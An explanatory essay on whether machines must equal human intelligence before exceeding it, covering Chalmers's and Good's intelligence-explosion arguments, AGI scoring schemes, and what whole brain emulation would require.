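# Must machines match human intelligence before surpassing it, and what would copying the brain require?

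## What do matching, surpassing and copying human intelligence mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as using language, planning and solving problems. Some thinkers have long expected such machines to surpass their makers. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Whole brain emulation instead aims to build a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. The two subjects are related because human beings are the only existing example of general intelligence, and copying the brain looks like an obvious way to produce more of it.

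A common argument joins them to show that machines more intelligent than people are a distant prospect. It consists of four claims:

1. A machine cannot surpass human intelligence until it matches it.
2. Matching human intelligence requires reproducing the brain.
3. Reproducing the brain requires whole-system understanding, meaning an explanation of how the brain's parts together produce thought, memory and behaviour.
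4. The brain is so complex that such understanding is far off.

If all four claims hold, machines that surpass human intelligence are also far off. Let U be the date when scientists understand the whole brain, R the date when someone reproduces it, M the date when a machine matches human intelligence, and S the date when a machine surpasses it. Claims 1 to 3 imply that S ≥ M ≥ R ≥ U, and under claim 4 U is late, so S is late too. The four claims don't imply that surpassing human intelligence is impossible.

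Each claim could be false even if the others are true. If engineers can reach human-level ability by a route other than the brain's, neuroscience could stay slow for a century without holding AI back. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris similarly described current AI to Quanta Magazine (2025) as a process of "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. A copy might need only component knowledge, meaning knowledge of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each responds to its inputs. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the first detailed roadmap for the project, adopts this as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a copy of the brain could arrive before an explanation of it. A machine might also pass people in the abilities that matter for some purpose while trailing them in others, and so in one sense surpass them before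 matching them. Finally, if brain science moved quickly, the wait would be short even if every dependency held. Any of these failures would remove this reason for thinking that machines beyond the human level are distant, but would not show that they are near.

Published versions of the argument differ from the four claims. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) conclude that a machine equal to a human being can never be built. William Rapaport (2023) lays out their reasoning premise by premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which is close to claim 2. But they see a permanent barrier rather than a long wait for understanding, because the brain is a complex system and, they argue, no mathematics can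 model such a system well enough to predict it. Rapaport objects that they have shown only the limits of current mathematical techniques. He adds that a machine only needs to fall within the range of human ability, which may not take a perfect model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument unchanged in their second edition.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a more modest case in a 2011 article. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he argued that the software for human-level AI would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch, and that all three were unlikely by 2045. Because the third route bypasses the brain, his argument did not rely on claim 2. He and his co-author, Mark Greaves, did hold something like claim 3. They argued that a complete diagram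 of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowing how everything works together, a comparison quoted in Khanna and Khanna's *Reaching the Singularity*. For claim 4, Allen and Greaves offered a "complexity brake", the idea that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level of understanding becomes. AI Impacts found too little support in the article to judge whether progress is that slow.

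### Human level and beyond

Human-level intelligence is intellectual ability at least equal to that of an average adult human, across a stated range of tasks. Different authors choose different people and different tasks, so a machine could meet one standard and fail another. Chalmers compares machines with the average human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI of human breadth, to have at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

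Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans in practically every field. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence should exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He also describes an intermediate level, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human but not vastly so, and bases a three-premise argument for superintelligence on these levels. "Surpassing human intelligence" can therefore mean beating an average adult, beating the best human, or far exceeding all humans, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

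All of these definitions concern what a machine does. For his purposes, Chalmers defines intelligence in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, so a machine could count as superintelligent whether or not it was conscious. Burnell and colleagues also leave open how a system produces its results. If a definition required a machine to work like a brain, claim 2 would be true by definition.

Talk of "levels" of intelligence suggests a single scale, but Chalmers concedes that there may be no single property that deserves to be called intelligence. The alternative is an ability profile, which scores a system separately on many abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and propose to score a machine on each by the percentage of people it outperforms. A machine above the median on all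 ten would match at least half of the human sample in every faculty, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone. A machine below the median on even one would probably struggle with some real-world work.

A profile of a system's separate abilities can predict failures that an overall score would miss. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate tasks by how much of each ability they demand, and rate systems on the same scales. In their example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system fails because the task needs level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2. Anyone who compared the averages would have expected it to succeed, because the system's average level is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

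AI systems have surpassed people at some tasks without matching them at everything, because their abilities are uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several systems and finds a similar pattern in all of them. Knowledge of facts and meanings, language and social cognition are among the strongest. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, are among the weakest. *A Definition of AGI* described the systems of 2025 as narrower than well-educated people overall but far better on some specific tasks. Whether such a system has reached human level depends on the rule for combining scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the 2025 systems did not pass the well-educated-adult test, because it requires parity across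 the whole profile.

### Capacity and performance

Capacity is what a system could learn or do, while performance is how well it does on a particular test on a particular occasion. Someone who has never learned chess will lose every game this week but might still have the capacity to become a strong player. According to Chalmers, a system with a capacity will show it if it is motivated enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. A poor score alone therefore doesn't show whether the system lacks the capacity or whether it lacked enough motivation or favourable circumstances.

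High scores need the same careful interpretation. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model (a system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce text of its own), which averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. That score depends on the competition as much as on the model. It is little help in predicting which problem the model will solve next or how well it will do on other mathematics tests. If the model's training included similar problems, the score overstates its ability. Test designers can also lower scores without requiring more skill, for example by putting ten easy sums in one question and giving credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

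Deciding what counts as the "system" is also difficult. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI model together with its harness (the tools, instructions and other software around it), since this is how people use it. They acknowledge that this has an awkward consequence, which is that the same model becomes more intelligent when it gets a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Anyone claiming that machines have matched human beings therefore has to specify which tools each side had.

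### What the brain is made of

The brain works through nerve cells, or neurons, which signal to one another. The inside of a resting neuron is negatively charged relative to the outside. BrainFacts' *Neuron Conversations* explains that when a neuron fires, the charge briefly reverses, and the change travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, at up to several hundred miles per hour. This electrical pulse is called a spike, or action potential, and a neuron may fire several in a second. At the end of the axon, the spike triggers the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross a tiny gap and attach to receptors on the next cell. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. The chemicals make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. According to the Mayo Clinic, the repetition of this process from neuron to neuron allows people to move, think and feel.

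The human brain is usually estimated to have about 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and counts another 84 billion cells in the whole brain that are not neurons. The mathematician Alain Goriely points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the 86 billion figure comes from four male brains, which support only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. Still, the highest of these figures is less than twice the lowest, so the brain's rough scale is not in doubt.

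The number of neurons in an animal's brain does not by itself determine how intelligent the animal is. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain, and found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Where the neurons are and how they connect also matter. A connectome is a map of those connections, showing which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

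### Simulation and emulation

"Copying" the brain can mean simulating it or emulating it. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, whatever happens inside the model. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. The terms come from computing, where an emulator lets a new computer run programs written for an old one by imitating the old machine's processor and memory, but not the electronics underneath. Even an emulation therefore leaves out detail below some level, and which level would be sufficient for a brain is an open question.

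Sandberg and Bostrom state the distinction formally. Describe a system by its state x at time t, a rule f that turns the present state and the input I into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the system if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This standard is too strict for a brain, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two copies that start almost identically behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy would do something the original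 might well have done, though not exactly what it did.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the difference matters with a hypothetical large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. On every subject the diary covers, it might be indistinguishable from an emulation of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, the model will most likely make up something plausible, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none.

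Maximilian Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute in 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. Rapaport places simulation and emulation at the two ends of a spectrum, and says simulation is the goal for many AI researchers, if not most. Claim 2 is therefore ambiguous. If "reproducing the brain" means reproducing what people can do, the claim is close to a truism and does not imply that AI needs neuroscience. The rest of the argument depends on the stronger reading, that matching human intelligence requires emulating the brain.

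Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. They treat accuracy separately, since a model built as an emulation can still predict the real brain badly. Building an emulation takes three capabilities. Researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living brain, both to learn how the cells behave and to check the model later. After death, they must map the brain's structure down to the synapses, usually by cutting the preserved tissue into ultrathin slices and imaging each one. They must also run the model on a computer, where they can test it against new recordings or connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

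## Must a machine equal human intelligence before it can exceed it?

The common argument begins with the claim that a machine cannot surpass human intelligence until it matches it. This looks like simple arithmetic, since a number that grows from 80 to 120 has to pass 100 on the way. But intelligence may not be a single number, and the word "until" could express any of these relationships between matching and surpassing:

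- Logical: a machine that is better than people at every ability is also at least as good as people at every ability.
- Temporal: before machines pull ahead, there must be a period when they and people are roughly equal.
- Causal: equality is the step from which superiority is built, for example because only a machine of human ability could design a better one.

The claim could be true in one of these senses and false in another.

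### The logical reading

Suppose testers compare a machine with people on a list of abilities. If the machine scores higher than people on every ability, then by definition it also scores at least as high on every one. So the date when a machine surpasses people cannot come before the date when it matches them.

However, the two dates can coincide. A system might be well ahead of people in nine abilities out of ten and slightly behind in the tenth. If the next version is slightly ahead in the tenth, it matches people and surpasses them on the same day. The logical reading therefore adds no delay beyond the time it takes to reach the human level. If matching people required a copy of the brain, as in claim 2, surpassing them at everything would require one too.

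Even this much holds only if "match" and "surpass" refer to the same standard. If surpassing people means having a higher overall score, but matching them means having every human ability, a machine could surpass people years before it matched them.

### The temporal reading

If intelligence were a single score that rose smoothly, a machine would have to equal the human score at some moment before exceeding it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, compare this to climbing a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but they don't all take the same path. A machine could likewise reach the human total with a very different mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

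Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She denies that strict AGI has to come before superintelligence. Chatbots already surpass people in some ways, so turning one into a strict AGI would mean making it worse at some things and better at others. Schneider warns that superintelligence might surprise people who expect AI that acts just like us to come first.

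Even on a single scale, machines might match human intelligence only briefly, or skip that stage. If scores from 90 to 110 count as roughly equal to human intelligence, an AI system could skip the range by scoring 85 in one version and 115 in the next. If progress is smooth, a machine that gains 5 points a year takes four years to cross the range, and one that gains 40 points a year takes six months.

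Some of the earliest writers on the subject expected machines to surpass human intelligence quickly. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to greater intelligence that passes through the human level. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby but only about a million of them to develop the human form. After that, engineers could probably build a machine baby at many times the expense, and a further small percentage increase in cost would produce a baby Isaac Newton, or better.

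Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which was badly wrong. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit below the level of gifted people, though he thought it more likely that there was no such limit. But his reasons for doubting that human intelligence is a natural limit do not depend on the date. He suggested that human neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and that a larger head might make people top-heavy. Computers do not share these bodily constraints. Chalmers similarly finds it unlikely that evolution has recently happened to come close to the upper limit of possible intelligence.

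### Combining uneven scores

The temporal reading is harder to apply when a machine has several separate abilities. Suppose human ability is set at 100 on each of five tests, and a machine scores 300, 150, 90, 60 and 40. Whether it has reached the human level depends on how the tester combines the scores.

| Rule | Machine's result | Verdict, with people at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by five) | 128 | Surpassed |
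| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the fifth root) | About 99 | Almost equal |
| Arithmetic mean with no credit above 100 | 78 | Below |
| Lowest score | 40 | Far below |

The arithmetic mean lets a large surplus in one ability make up for shortages in others. In this example, the machine's 200 extra points on the first test more than cancel the 110 points it loses on the last three. The geometric mean works with proportions, so being twice as good as people at one thing offsets being half as good at another, and a zero on any test makes the whole result zero. If the tester caps each score at 100, the human level, strengths beyond that level cannot offset weaknesses. Using the lowest score as the overall result is the strictest rule.

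None of these rules is correct for every purpose. A company that can give the machine the first two kinds of work and leave the rest to its staff will care mostly about the scores of 300 and 150. If the machine has to do a job alone that needs all five abilities, its success may depend on the ability where it scores 40. The answer also depends on how the tests assign numbers. A score of 300 is supposed to mean that the machine is three times as able as a person, but many tests can only show which of two performers is better.

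Suppose the machine's developers work only on its weak points until its scores are 300, 150, 100, 100 and 100. On the day it first matches people at everything, it is already three times as good as they are at one thing and one and a half times as good at another. If all five abilities had instead improved in the same proportion, the scores on that day would be 750, 375, 225, 150 and 100. In both cases, the machine is never roughly equal to people in all five abilities at once, and it could be only if the developers held back its best ones.

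The example also shows how claim 1 can fail if someone judges surpassing by the arithmetic mean but matching by the lowest score. That person will say that the machine surpassed people when it averaged 128 but has not yet matched them, so S has come before M.

### Testing machines on human abilities

Researchers have tried to replace invented numbers like these with measurements. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, the source of the well-educated-adult standard. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding groups of test scores that tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each broad ability into narrower ones. For example, working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate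 information in active attention, includes remembering a short list of words and updating the list after a series of changes.

The definition covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as artificial general intelligence. The table shows the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, two large language models from OpenAI.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
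|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, such as the gist of a story or a user's correction from an earlier conversation. Progress between the two models was also uneven. The reasoning score rose from 0 to 7 in about two years, while the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. These results date from October 2025 and cover only these two models, so they do not show how later systems would score.

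The table measures how closely a system matches a well-educated adult, not how far it surpasses one. GPT-5 received ten points for mathematics because it could do the mathematics that the definition expects of such an adult, and a system that could do far more would also receive ten. This is deliberate, because the definition covers abilities that well-educated individuals often have, rather than the combined skills of all such people. The definition also leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict which jobs a system could do.

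The total has attracted the same criticism as the arithmetic mean in the example. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points treats abilities as if they could compensate for one another, so an exceptional score in one area can hide a complete absence in another. A geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores would be zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. It earns nine points for speed, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. He adds that many models of the time made up for this lack of memory by taking in very large amounts of text at once or by looking things up in an external store.

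This criticism applies to scores in the middle of the range. At 100 points every ability is at its maximum, so all the rules for combining scores give the same answer. The total is therefore much better for showing whether a system has reached the target than how far away it is. A system at 90 might be slightly weak in every ability or lack one entirely.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that psychologists established the theory of human abilities before anyone applied it to AI, but the designers of the AI test used their own judgment to adapt the tests to machines, weight the ten abilities and set the pass mark. The paper also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system must do more than perform well when a person prompts it. The percentile scores that Burnell and colleagues proposed don't stop at the level of a well-educated adult. They could show, for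 example, that a machine had beaten 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning. But once a machine beats everyone in the sample, a percentage cannot show how far ahead it is.

### Is there anything to surpass?

Some critics reject the idea of a human level of intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also argues that people do not have general-purpose minds and that AI systems will not have them either. If he is right, claim 1 is meaningless rather than false, and so are many predictions of superintelligence.

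Kelly has good reason to reject a single scale, but his conclusion is too strong, because comparisons can make sense without one. If one athlete beats another at running, swimming and cycling, she is the better athlete at those sports, and nobody has to decide how many metres of swimming equal a kilometre of cycling. Likewise, a machine that beat people at every ability on an agreed list would have surpassed them on that list. The comparison is unclear only when each side is ahead at something, as in the example of the five tests.

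Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, raises a different objection with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and making sense of what they see. People think of themselves as general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is extraordinary by human standards, but it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

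Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the relevant sense because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and say it would matter little even if true. People have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both main points can be true, since the first is about what a brain could do with unlimited resources and the second is about what it can do in a lifetime.

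The dispute matters for how researchers define AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the well-educated-adult standard as inconsistent because it treats human cognition as general. They would rather aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and also do useful things that people cannot. But they object mainly to the word "general". Researchers can still ask whether a machine equals people across a stated range of tasks, and the example of Carlsen depends on such a comparison. If anything, their account of the human level as an accident of evolution makes it easier to see how machines could surpass people.

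Chilson and Schwitzgebel explore the implications of uneven abilities further than Kelly or LeCun. They hold that a system has more general intelligence if it can use information to reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any formula for weighting them is arbitrary. One formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible one might give a very different number. They expect AI to remain what they call "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with surprising errors that few people would make. These errors are weaker evidence against general intelligence than sceptics suppose. People fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a different kind of mind, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

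They also think this uneven pattern is much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. If they are right, machines could surpass people in most of the ways that matter without ever matching them in every way. That would help anyone who defends claim 1 with the strictest definitions, because S and M would both lie in the far future or never arrive. But the claim would then offer little support for the view that powerful machines are far off.

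In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers discusses a milder version of the worry, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on human beings. Chalmers answers that such a measure at least captures something people care about, so a machine that far exceeded humans on it would be enormously significant.

### The causal reading

The idea that machines would match human intelligence on the way to exceeding it owes much to I. J. Good, who set out the best-known form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which is far better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, resulting in what Good called an "intelligence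 explosion".

Good's argument begins with a machine already far more intelligent than people, so it leaves open whether machines must equal people first. He does say that the designers of the first such machine would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". The first "or" allows for designers who know how people think but not how neurons produce thought.

Chalmers adds the missing stages. He labels his three levels "AI" (the average human or above), "AI+" (above the most intelligent human) and "AI++" (superintelligence). His argument has three premises:

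1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

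Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that people could emulate a brain, and that if unguided evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. He bases the extension premise on people usually being able to improve on a method that works. He bases the amplification premise on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

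In the extension premise, an improvement in the method leads to AI+, and human engineers could make that improvement themselves. So the human level can come first in the sequence without the causal reading being true. The human-level machine shows that the method works, but it need not do any of the designing. People built chess programs that play better than they do, for example, without help from a human-level machine. Chalmers also describes a route to greater-than-human intelligence that skips human-level AI, in which people enhance their own brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants.

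Chalmers allows that the cycle of self-improvement could begin below the human level. Suppose a system with an overall ability of 80, where people are at 100, could design a successor 10% better than itself, and each successor could do the same. The next three systems would score 88, about 97 and about 106. The process depends on the ability to design a better system, and that ability need not begin at 100. He cautions, however, that humans are the clearest case of a system able to start such a process, and that it is not obvious whether less intelligent systems could.

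### Self-improvement without an intelligence scale

If critics such as Kelly are right that there is no single scale of intelligence, the three premises seem to lose their meaning. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a specific capacity, G, that observers can compare between systems. Programming ability is one of his candidates for G.

Let G(x) be the amount of this capacity that system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest amount of it that x could build into another system. G amplifies itself, starting from people, if two conditions hold. First, people can create a system with more of G than they have. Second, whenever one system in the resulting line has more of G than another, its advantage in G′ is at least as large in proportion:

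G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people build a system with δ times their own amount of G, where δ is greater than 1. By the second condition, that system can build one with at least δ times its own amount, or δ² times the human amount. After n generations, the newest system has at least δⁿ times the human amount. If δ is 1.1 and each generation has 10% more G than the last, G passes 100 times the human amount in the 49th generation.

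A machine that was superb at programming and nothing else might not matter much to most people. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, H, which is something people care about, such as the ability to do science. His argument requires only that any level of H will come with a high enough level of G, even if the two rise at different rates. A weaker link would also be enough, where systems with more G are better at creating other systems with high levels of H.

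This version answers the causal reading more directly than the three premises do. The process has to pass the human level only in G. A machine could be far worse than people at remembering conversations or recognising objects while it improved the design of its successors, and some of those successors might then be better at both.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present these ideas in a 2009 talk and criticized them on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, had given no positive reasons for his premises, and had protected them with a condition that amounted to "true unless something proves it false". He also called G an unspecified quantity with an unspecified link to an unspecified set of abilities.

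Chalmers's paper the next year answers some of this. It defines the three levels and gives reasons for each premise. It also narrows the meaning of "defeater", so that the argument would be wrong if people turned out to lack the capacity to build such machines. But Pigliucci's complaint about G still has force. Chalmers states the conditions a self-amplifying capacity would have to meet, but he does not identify one and show by measurement that it meets them. His case for programming ability is that it would be "not unreasonable" to expect it to qualify.

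Nearly everything then depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would never stop, but they would total only about 21% over the starting point. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In his reply to critics, he says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this issue, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

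The science-fiction author Ted Chiang has made a related objection. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes him as saying that many people have an IQ of 130, and some have 160, yet none of them has been able to raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100. If intelligent people could create more intelligence, this ought to be one of the easier cases. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because teachers and doctors have to work with a brain that already exists, while a programmer can change any part of a program or start again.

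Chalmers reports that a teacher in one of his audiences raised a similar challenge by replacing "designing machines" with "teaching" in Good's argument. By that reasoning, a superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but none has occurred. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. Software may not have the same limits, but the proportionality thesis still needs to be tested on machines. The test is whether systems that are better at designing AI produce successors that are better at it by at least the same proportion. A machine could pass that test and still be far worse than an average adult at other things.

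## Must a machine copy the brain to match human intelligence?

Claim 2 of the common argument is that a machine can match human intelligence only by reproducing the brain. The obvious support for this claim is that a perfect copy of a brain would have the same abilities as the original, but that shows only that copying is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Flying, for example, is sufficient to get from London to Paris but not necessary, because travellers can take the train. To show that copying the brain is necessary, someone would have to rule out every alternative, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject every route on principle, so their objection would rule out a copy as well.

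### One function, several mechanisms

Multiple realizability is the idea that different physical structures can have the same psychological properties. *Everything and More*, a philosophy paper on whole brain emulation, gives the example of creatures with silicon "brains". If such creatures had beliefs, having beliefs would not depend on having neurons. They could plausibly have beliefs if a belief is defined by the role it plays, such as arising from perception and guiding action. According to the paper, the same reasoning is less convincing for experiences, such as seeing something as green. But human-level intelligence is a matter of what a machine can do, so it does not depend on whether the reasoning holds for experiences.

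*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the simpler example of sorting a list, which can be done in many ways. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while insertion sort takes one item at a time and puts it in its place. Both produce the same sorted list, and a computer, a brain or a group of people could carry out either.

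The material can change while the method stays the same, or both can change. Whole brain emulation would change only the material, because it would run the brain's method on a computer. Claim 2 is false if a different method could also produce human abilities. The sorting example makes this easy to imagine but does not prove it, since some problems might have only one practical solution.

Some philosophers object that the body is part of the mind, and that moving around is part of thinking, not just an aid to it. *Everything and More* replies that this view places more limits on a machine's surroundings than on its hardware. The machine would need something like senses and muscles, and objects to interact with, but providing these should be far easier than reproducing a brain.

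The aeroplane is the usual example of matching nature without copying it. Birds and aeroplanes both stay up by pushing air downwards, but an aeroplane has no feathers and uses engines instead of flapping its wings for thrust. The comparison also fits the uneven abilities of AI systems, because aeroplanes are much faster than birds but cannot land on a twig.

However, flight, unlike intelligence, has an agreed measure of success, since anyone can see whether a machine is in the air and check how far it goes. It also has a well-established theory, aerodynamics, which explains how any wing produces lift. Engineers therefore know that a wing's shape matters more than its feathers, but they have no comparable theory to show which features of the brain they can leave out. The aeroplane shows only that claim 2 could be false.

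*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, instead compares AI to glass crystals that imitate a diamond's sparkle, and brain emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. The glass is good enough for someone who wants sparkle, but it can't cut steel. An AI system might likewise do well on familiar tasks and fail at others, as the model trained on a diary would. Finding out whether it does requires testing each ability separately.

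### The evolutionary argument

One of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI does not involve copying a brain at all. It has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and did so mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human intelligence without using intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should in principle be able to do the same much faster. They might evolve a population of programs through variation and selection, or build a simple system with a learning algorithm and expose it to the right environment. He also mentions writing the whole program by hand, but doubts that this will succeed.

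Evolution produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding of it and no existing example to copy. A similar search by engineers would not have to end in the same design. Someone might object that evolution produced a brain, so its success shows only that brains can be intelligent. That is a fair point about the result, but the argument relies on how evolution reached it.

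The second premise is easier to doubt. Chalmers accepts that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for people to duplicate. He also warned in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

Evolution's success is also weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if evolution led to human-level intelligence on only one suitable planet in a trillion, anyone wondering about the odds would live on a planet where it had happened. People would therefore observe the same outcome whether it was almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. Some abilities evolved separately in several groups of animals, which is some evidence that those abilities, at least, did not depend on a rare accident. The evolutionary argument therefore gives a reason to think that another route exists, but little basis for estimating how long it would take.

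### What AI took from neuroscience

AI researchers have borrowed from the brain since the field began. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, trace the history back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who modelled the neuron as a logical gate. Such a threshold unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold θ:

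output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

When the unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1, a threshold of 2 means it switches on only if both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 1, either input is enough. Frank Rosenblatt later turned this model into a machine that could learn. Modern artificial neural networks contain huge numbers of similar units, though most give graded outputs rather than switching on or off.

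Convolutional networks, which made computers much better at recognising images, came from research on vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual part of a cat's brain processes images in stages. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun built networks with similar stages, in which early layers detect simple features such as edges across the whole image and later layers combine them.

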